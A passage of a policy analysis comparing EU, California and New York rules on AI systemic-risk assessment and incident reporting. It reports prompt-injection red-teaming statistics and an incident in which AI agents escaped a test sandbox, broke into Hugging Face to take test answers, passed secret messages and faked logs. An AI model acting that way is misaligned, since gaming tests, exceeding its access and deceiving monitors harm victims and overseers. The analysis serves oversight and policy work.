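| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

These are the scores at the hardest level. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

Mythos 5.1 scored within the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. Its score was so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure differences in ability near the threshold. Also, Claude played the people the campaign targeted, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

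Both limitations are real, but they leave open the possibility that the model has reached Tier 2. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Under that approach, Mythos 5.1 would count as Tier 2. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests. Anthropic says it is strengthening its mitigations while it develops a better evaluation, which partly provides such a margin.

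The test also covers only part of the Code's description of harmful manipulation, which includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. A model's skill at running thousands of fake accounts is weak evidence of whether it could persuade the six generals whom the plotters in case 10 might need.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but says it is in the "early stages" of finding an approach to manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, because influence depends on audiences and platforms that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce. But the Code requires an assessment before release. It also requires capability tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's public summary contains none, though the full framework may include them.

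OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes, and it does not mention high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories do not consistently assess manipulation more fully than Meta, the only one of the seven developers that refused to sign the Code. Meta's 2025 framework has no threshold for manipulation, but the frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed, have none either. Microsoft and Amazon wrote theirs before the Code was finished, so their omissions are weak evidence about the effect of signing. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, also differ widely in how fully they assess manipulation.

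Changes at a single company are better evidence of the Code's influence. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, its list also included harmful manipulation. SB 53 did not require the addition, so the Code is the more likely reason. But the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and Anthropic may have left it out of the announcement because SB 53 does not cover it.

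The unevenness is partly due to testing methods being more mature for some risks than for others. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) described cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the evaluation of manipulation as at an early stage.

### Harms outside the four

None of the frameworks in the table identifies a systemic risk such as a market crash or a concentration of power. Automated AI research comes closest to a fifth category, because Anthropic, Google and Amazon all track it separately. But the Code treats AI that improves AI as one way humans could lose control, and OpenAI also classifies it under loss of control. Anthropic's threshold is part of its voluntary policy, so it is not evidence that the search required by the Code found a new risk.

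OpenAI describes only in general terms how it searches for risks. It draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. It "currently" identifies the four specified categories, but does not list the other risks it considered or explain why it left them out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a fuller account could look like. METR, a research group that tests AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and does not present it as its own view of an ideal framework. In one version, the developer publishes the specific risks it considered for each model and its reasons for including or excluding them. A reader could then see whether the developer had considered a trading crash, for example, and challenge its reasons for excluding it.

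OpenAI's definition of systemic risk could also narrow the company's search for risks. The definition "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, and its only measure of severity is the state laws' threshold, which the Code does not have. The word "includes" leaves room for other harms, but an employee guided by that threshold might discard the dosing error because the deaths were spread across 300 hospitals, or the trading crash because it damaged nobody's property.

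Both companies also test for harms outside the four, but do not treat them as systemic risks. Anthropic's system card reports on discrimination, political bias, election integrity, child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. Several of these correspond to examples that the Code directs signatories to consider, including public mental health and democratic processes.

In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) without instructions from the product it ran in, and 94% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. Anthropic revised those instructions before launch to correct a weakness its experts had found, and it encouraged other companies that build on the model to add comparable safeguards. But self-harm is not one of the categories in the compliance framework, so the framework has no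 risk tier for judging whether 60% is good enough.

OpenAI has tested something close to case 4. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, GPT-6 Astra behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it is acting as an agent and someone asks it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud. This kind of test measures how the model handles the request, whereas a capability threshold would measure how much the model would help a bomber who got around its refusals.

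The frameworks both companies publish for SB 53 also go beyond the state definition of catastrophic risk. Both cover manipulation, and OpenAI's second cyber tier covers models that give substantial help to small organisations, including attackers who direct every step, as in case 2. However, each document serves two laws, so the Code explains this extra coverage better than SB 53 does.

The extra coverage might still have legal force in California. If a developer promised in its framework to test every model for manipulation and then stopped, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to comply with its own framework, even though manipulation is not a catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that only the parts of the document about catastrophic risk count as its "frontier AI framework" under the statute. OpenAI's current wording commits it to so little on manipulation that the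 question may not arise.

### Who tests the models from outside

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself. It also engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch a model. It has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports external testing of that ability.

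For manipulation, Anthropic describes its own evaluation and mentions no outside evaluator. The Code requires an outside evaluator unless an exemption applies. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models would be hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, which scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on voter suppression and 5 points higher on polarisation. It would fit Opus 5.5 better, because the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable on this test than the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have relied on the exemption for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, or it may have named an outside evaluator in a Model Report that only the AI Office has seen.

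OpenAI's framework is less definite than the Code. The company "may" seek input from external experts, and this "may" include independent evaluators. That wording is enough for SB 53, but to comply with the Code, OpenAI would need to do more than it commits to in its public summary or qualify for an exemption.

The value of an outside test also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. These filters stop dangerous requests or pass them to an older model. In one outside security test, roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test fairly reflects what customers will experience, but it would understate what Fable 5.1 could do for an attacker who got past the filters. Anthropic also says that some external evaluators test versions without harmlessness training, which would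 better show the model's underlying abilities.

### Alleged breaches and independent reviews

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and did not do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

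OpenAI's framework includes loss of control among the risks the company estimates. It also says the company documents its results in a report and publishes details in system cards or other material at launch.

OpenAI could argue that Astra's system card contains enough information, since the law accepts disclosure in that form. The card would still need to cover loss of control in enough detail to count as a summary of an assessment. OpenAI could also point out that its tiers for this risk, except those on self-improvement, are exploratory. That would help explain why an assessment was tentative, but it would not excuse OpenAI for omitting the assessment altogether.

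California has sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A coalition of nonprofits has sued five frontier developers over similar events. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July intrusion and that an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

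In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither label comes with a number, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was.

Independent reviewers have mostly compared documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' practices to the Code's safety measures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not test the models.

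Such reviews can find missing information, but a clearly described test can still be weak. Anthropic was transparent about why its manipulation test was inconclusive, but readers still don't know whether the model can manipulate people.

### Methods for finding unlisted risks

The two main methods for finding a risk outside the four are open-ended red teaming and structured risk modelling. In open-ended red teaming, people or automated attackers try to provoke harmful behaviour without following a fixed list of questions. Structured risk modelling means working through possible causes and effects on paper.

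Vanschoren recommends red teaming and continuous monitoring after release because fixed benchmarks may miss complex harms that nobody foresaw. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only very specific problems. Some also rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show that results can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker and ran it against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without Anthropic's extra detection tools, 9% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained another attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 57% of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. With the detection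 tools on, the success rates were 2% for the first attacker and 13% for the second.

All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, the older model that answered when a filter for dangerous cyber requests blocked Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent misuse by customers, but it exposed users to these attacks. Separate expert teams would have missed this harm if one had tested only the filter and the other only the new model.

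Red teaming is limited when a harm depends on the outside world. A tester can try to trick an agent into making a bad trade, but cannot watch thousands of firms' agents react to one another in a real market. Testers also have to recognise that a result is harmful. A small change in how a chatbot describes two political parties might look harmless in each conversation and matter only when repeated across 50 million voters.

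Structured risk modelling can start from those wider effects. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review several approaches and draw on a workshop with 22 experts. One approach, by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the methods that engineers use to assess nuclear reactors:

1. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.
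2. For each item, they look for harms that could arise because the system is competent and harms that could arise because it is not.
3. They trace pathways forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from each part of society to the features that could damage it.
4. They place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions and uncertainties.

An assessor working backward from the power supply would ask what could cut it off. One possible cause is a skilled cyberattack, which the assessor could also identify from a list of dangerous capabilities. Another is a model that misreads a sensor, as in case 9, a kind of failure that the second step specifically covers.

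Once assessors have a pathway, they need to estimate its probability. A Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of each event depends on others, can help when the steps share a cause. In the earlier water utility example, a model obtained a password with probability 0.3 and then did damage with probability 0.5. Suppose those figures are averages over two equally common kinds of utility:

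| Utility | Model obtains the password | Model does damage with a password | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

In this invented example, multiplying the two averages gives 15%, but the true figure is 21% because the utilities that give away passwords are also the ones with weak controls. If separate teams each measured one average, they would underestimate the risk even if both measurements were exact. In practice, many of the numbers would have to come from experts, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from them.

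Finding every important pathway is harder still. The reactor methods assume that engineers can specify most failures in advance, which does not hold for general-purpose models used in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables, and they treat coverage of the full range of risks as an open question. They also find no consensus on what "state of the art" risk modelling is, although the Code requires signatories to use it. A signatory could therefore defend quite a basic method, and the AI Office would have no agreed standard for rejecting it.

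A developer can state explicitly that its assessment assumes its list of threats is complete. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can challenge that claim by proposing a pathway to harm that the company missed. But the claim concerns only misalignment, so it does not cover a trading crash or a dosing error.

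Research on these methods also concentrates on risks already listed in law. Jackson and colleagues analyze only catastrophic misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains and parts of loss of control. They leave out questions specific to algorithmic bias and worker displacement, though they expect some of their findings about method to apply there too.

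## How a harm nobody named can gain an assessor later

A harm that starts without an assessor can gain one in two ways. Someone can report an incident to an authority, giving it a reason to press developers about the harm, or someone with the power to amend the code or law can do so. In the EU, either route could work for most serious harms. In California and New York, two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the same definition of catastrophic risk that excludes the harm, and the other two involve stolen or uncontrolled models. No state agency can change that definition.

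### What triggers a report

The Code calls a reportable event a "serious incident", and the state laws call it a "critical safety incident". A signatory of the Code must report if its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if the signatory has good reason to suspect that it did.

| Event | EU Code: deadline for the first report | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it meets one of the tests below |
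| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Stolen or altered weights, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
| One death | 10 days | If it results from loss of control or stolen weights |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health | 15 days | Bodily injury from loss of control or stolen weights |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | If a catastrophic risk has materialised |
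| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only if one of the harms above follows | Reportable without any harm, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating. New York's 72-hour limit also runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay the report by delaying its conclusion. In both states, a developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours, but only if it counts as a critical safety incident.

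Many harms would therefore reach the AI Office and neither state:

- A chatbot encourages a user's delusion for months, and the user becomes severely ill.
- A hiring agent rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity, in breach of EU equality law.
- An agent at a sewage works misjudges a valve setting and poisons a river.
- A gang directs a model through a damaging ransomware attack.
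- Patients die from a dosing error, or people die in a blackout or a conventional bombing, as in cases 5, 9 and 4.

The Code's triggers fit less well when a harm is spread across society. A model that sways an election may cause no injury or damage, and a signatory could deny breaching any law that protects fundamental rights. The trading crash might count as serious harm to property, since the Code does not exclude share values as the state laws do, but a company could reply that falling prices are a loss rather than damage. These two harms might not be reported to any authority under any of the three texts.

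The states require more than the Code only in the last row of the table. If a model disables its developer's monitoring and the developer catches it in time, the Code treats the event as a near miss, which the signatory must consider in its own assessments but need not report as a serious incident. The states require a report if the deception reveals enough added risk.

### How the state triggers handled the Hugging Face intrusion

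The first public test of the state triggers came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents built on two of the models broke out of the closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems to take the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

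California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. A deputy director told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why that is at least arguable. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur. The fourth, deception by a model, has three conditions:

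1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

They thought OpenAI arguably met the second condition, because the company was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real business. They were unsure about the first, because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever monitors it, so the first condition looks much easier to meet than it did when the state official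 gave his answer.

Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion injured nobody and cost little, and they see it as far removed from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars of property. But the condition concerns what an incident reveals about risk, and an incident that does little damage can still reveal a lot. These agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, though not on the scale it requires. A regulator could reasonably have decided the other way, and New York's office will face the same question from January, because the state's definition is identical. Illinois has also copied the definition in SB 315.

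Under the Code, the intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The signatory does not have to judge whether the event makes a catastrophe more likely. The main doubt is whether the AI Act covered both models, since one was unreleased. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of them triggered SB 53. Mission Local adds that the law did not cover an earlier incident in May either, when OpenAI agents took over a German website, which became public only through a Reuters report. The Office of Emergency Services defended the result, saying that the legislature did not mean to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That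 is a fair description of the statute, but it means California learns about such events only when a company, a victim or a journalist chooses to publish them.

### Whether a report leads to an assessment

A report puts an event in front of an authority, but it does not by itself make anyone study the pathway that caused it. The Code connects the two. In the chapter published by the European Commission, a serious incident feeds back into the developer's own work at several points:

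- The signatory takes the incident into account in its continuous assessment of the model, and broadens or repeats the assessment if the results call for it.
- It considers serious incidents and near misses when it next compiles its list of candidate risks.
- It reviews its whole framework if the incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

A signatory must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. For each of these updates, it must repeat the full process, starting with identifying risks.

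In the case of the user whose delusion a chatbot encouraged, the signatory reports the illness within 15 days and must consider it in its next search for risks, under risks to public mental health. The signatory could still drop the risk by arguing that older chatbots also encouraged delusions, but the AI Office would already have the incident on file and could ask to see the reasoning.

An incident at one company can also affect its competitors if they hear about it, because signatories must consider incidents involving "similar models". The AI Office has to keep the reports confidential, so competitors would hear about an incident only if it became public or the Office issued a general warning that did not identify the company.

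The states have no such chain. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must review the framework once a year. Neither statute requires the developer to assess or reassess a harm because it has occurred. The incident reports would also give officials little information. Both laws require the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what this would have left out after the Hugging Face intrusion, including how strong the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. The Code, by contrast, calls for the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

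### California's review of who is covered

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on changes to the three definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The requirement does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department is to favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify, and to align them with federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

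The review can therefore lead to more companies assessing harms the law already names. If the legislature lowered the revenue threshold from $500 million to $300 million, the developer from the first section, which has $400 million in revenue, would have to write a framework and assess the risk of a pathogen attack. It would still not have to assess the risk of a trading crash or a dosing error. The review also excludes specialised systems such as drug-design tools, because it covers only frontier foundation models.

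The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the enacted law, even a change to the revenue threshold needs a new statute.

SB 53's review clause covers only which companies are at the frontier, so new threats have to be added by ordinary amendment. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom described the law more broadly, telling Mission Local that the legislature designed it "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

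That process has begun. In August 2026 OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, called for California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state:

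- set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- widen incident reporting
- gain the power to order an emergency shutdown
- gain the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its successor without human input

Wider incident reporting could alert the state to another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The effect on which harms developers assess is harder to predict. None of these recommendations is law yet, and none would change the definition of catastrophic risk. But a state that wrote its own baseline standards could include tests for manipulation or for errors in hospitals if the legislature allowed it.

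Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, these laws deal with who is qualified to assess a model. They may make outside assessors easier to find, but they do not add to the harms developers must examine.

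### What New York's office could add

New York has given more power to its agency, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. Under section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The examples given are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

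DIGIT could clearly make a rule requiring a fuller account of each critical safety incident, because the act gives that as an example. It could probably also ask for reports of incidents that fall just short of the definition, such as a breakout that injures nobody. The act's phrase "information to facilitate safety and transparency" does not mention catastrophic risk, and its examples are not exhaustive. A developer would object that the legislature carefully defined which incidents must be reported and that a rule cannot override that definition.

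A rule requiring every developer to test for manipulation would almost certainly exceed DIGIT's authority under section 1429, which allows new duties to report or publish but not a duty to run tests. DIGIT might achieve some of the same effect by requiring developers to publish a list of the large-scale harms they have examined and their reasons for leaving others out. A company could comply by stating publicly that it had not examined manipulation, though some companies might prefer to run the test. The publication requirement would also be open to challenge, since a court could decide that the act's purpose extends only to catastrophic risk.

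From January 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders and include any updates to the act that it recommends. Unlike California's Department of Technology, it can propose a new definition of catastrophic risk or a second category of harm.

Governor Hochul has also established a state research centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its subjects include whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, can produce dangerous results or can compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). These subjects are much broader than catastrophic risk, and the centre's findings could support a recommendation from DIGIT. But the RAISE Act does not make the centre responsible for assessing any harm.

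### Two New York bills

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, introduced two bills on 15 May 2026 that would strengthen the act. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. DIGIT would have to consider other jurisdictions' laws, which could include the EU's. It would also have to review its standards every year in light of new science, critical safety incidents and any gaps it had found.

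The standards would address the complaint that a developer can comply with a weak test. They would do little about a harm that nobody named, because their purpose would be to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT could require a better test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but the annual search for gaps would be limited to harms that fit the existing definition of catastrophic risk.

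The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026) would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its own framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and state officials could inspect the full report.

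The verifier would judge a developer against the developer's own document, so the bill could affect harms beyond catastrophic risk. Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation, so a verifier might check whether the company had done the tests it promised. A company that wanted to avoid this could remove the promise or move it to a voluntary policy.

Both bills went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, and neither appears to have become law. New York's two-year legislative term ends at the close of 2026, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce any unpassed bill in January 2027.

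### How the EU can direct a developer's search

The AI Office can respond to a new risk faster by sending signatories information than by changing the text, since they must consider that information when they search for risks. The Scientific Panel can also supply such information, as can other bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If the Office saw that trading agents built on one model were starting to sell at the same time, it could write to every signatory, and each would have to consider the risk in its next search.

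A signatory could still decide that the risk did not pass the filter for systemic risk. But the Code's recital on interpretation requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act, so the Office has some influence over the filter too. For example, the Office could issue guidance telling providers to compare each new model with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous one. The Court of Justice could later reject that reading, but until then a signatory would need a good reason to ignore the guidance.

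The Scientific Panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents or conduct its own evaluation of the model, which makes the Commission an assessor of that harm. No state agency can take on this role under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Revising the Code would be slower but more certain, because a fifth specified risk would bind every signatory without any argument over the filter. The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year interval would put the first review in mid-2027. A company that objected to the new risk could presumably refuse to sign the revised Code, as Meta refused to sign the current one. Changing the Act's definition of systemic risk would bind Meta as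 well, but that requires new EU legislation. No revision of the Code had been published by early December 2026.

### What each authority receives and can demand

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | Critical safety incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus registration details | Full frameworks, Model Reports and serious incident reports |
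| Can demand more | The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do so | DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule | The Commission can require documents and access to models |
| Can fine | The attorney general, through the courts | The attorney general, through the courts; DIGIT, for registration failures | The Commission |

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than either state's. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million. The same company could owe California at most $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York at most $1 million for a first violation. Both states' penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report critical safety incidents, but neither state's law sets a civil penalty if they fail to do so.

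New York's registration rule adds a little pressure. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false, which adds up to $365,000 over a year, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

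New York can also share what it receives more widely. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other public bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly allows California's officials to share incident and whistleblower reports, but does not mention sharing the summaries. A warning in a summary might therefore stay with the Office of Emergency Services, even if another agency knew more about the danger.

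Both states can also accept incident reporting under a federal law in place of their own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law does not require one, so the state might not learn of incidents at all. No suitable federal law exists yet.

The state agencies are still hiring. DIGIT got its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's new enforcement unit, which will also develop policy proposals, was recruiting in November, according to EconoTimes. With so few people, an agency may struggle to investigate an incident even when it has the power to ask questions.

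In Europe, the AI Office has requested information from model providers, but no fine against a provider had become public by early December. In California, it is unclear whether anyone has filed a critical safety incident report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

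California's first official figures will come from annual reports starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers, both in anonymised and aggregated form. The incident report covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it need not mention the Hugging Face intrusion if the office keeps its view of that event.

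## What earlier drafts covered and why it was dropped

Seven of the eleven cases fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York, and no state agency can change that definition. Lawmakers in both states first considered broader wording. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered five of the seven. During drafting, the EU Code's list of compulsory risks shrank from six to four, but the search for other risks went from optional to compulsory.

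### SB 1047's catch-all clause

The full text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "critical harm" as any of the following that a model causes or materially enables:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries them out or gives "precise instructions" for them
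- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if a human who did the same would commit a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity"

The last item is a catch-all clause that extends the list to other harms of comparable severity. It sets no requirement about what the model did. Developers would have had to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the clause would have made them look beyond weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. The bill also had no "single incident" rule and left "mass casualties" undefined.

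A court might have read the clause narrowly, because courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before them. A developer could have argued that the named harms all involve weapons, attacks or crimes, and that a hospital's dosing error does not. The better answer is that the clause compares harms by severity, and 600 deaths are as severe as many attacks. But the harm must also be to "public safety and security", which fits a lethal blackout much better than a fall in share prices.

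The clause drew little specific criticism. An earlier version referred to "other comparably severe threats", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing that year. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill, and its requests for broader coverage concerned the named harms. It wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, partly because developers could hardly establish such a figure in early testing. It also wanted property damage from CBRN weapons to count.

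On the other side, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". This is close to a criticism of the catch-all clause, but the association was criticizing the whole bill. The committee called some of the language "arguably overly vague", but it was discussing the outside guidance that developers had to follow.

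Newsom's veto message did not mention the clause either. As quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in "high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. Hospitals and power grids are both high-risk environments, and SB 1047's catch-all clause could have covered the dosing error and the blackout, but the law Newsom signed a year later covers neither.

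The best recorded explanation for leaving a catch-all out of SB 53 comes from the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. It advised lawmakers to focus on the danger that AI adds to existing technology. The privacy committee presented SB 53's definition as applying that advice and capturing "only the most dire situations". Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the group's finding that evidence was growing about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which roughly match the three kinds of conduct in the enacted definition. A catch-all would have made developers look for harms supported by less evidence, though neither the committee nor the sponsor expressly rejected one.

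### How SB 53 narrowed in the summer of 2025

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 already had a closed list, but several items were broader than they are now.

| | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harms that count together | Those from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Those from a "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
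| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or "a serious or violent felony", with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Falls in share values | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Models | Any foundation model from a large developer | Only models above the compute threshold |

The privacy committee's amendments of 16 July lowered the number of victims from 100 to 50 but kept both "scheme, or course of conduct" and "assist in a cyberattack". The other changes came later, so for a few weeks SB 53 combined the lower threshold with the broader conduct.

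The word "scheme" would have settled some of the hardest questions about the current definition. The six-month scam with two million victims would have counted as one scheme, and the escaped model's two $600 million thefts would arguably have been one course of conduct. The reference to felonies would also have filled gaps in the current definition, because California's statutory lists of serious and violent felonies include arson, kidnapping and voluntary manslaughter.

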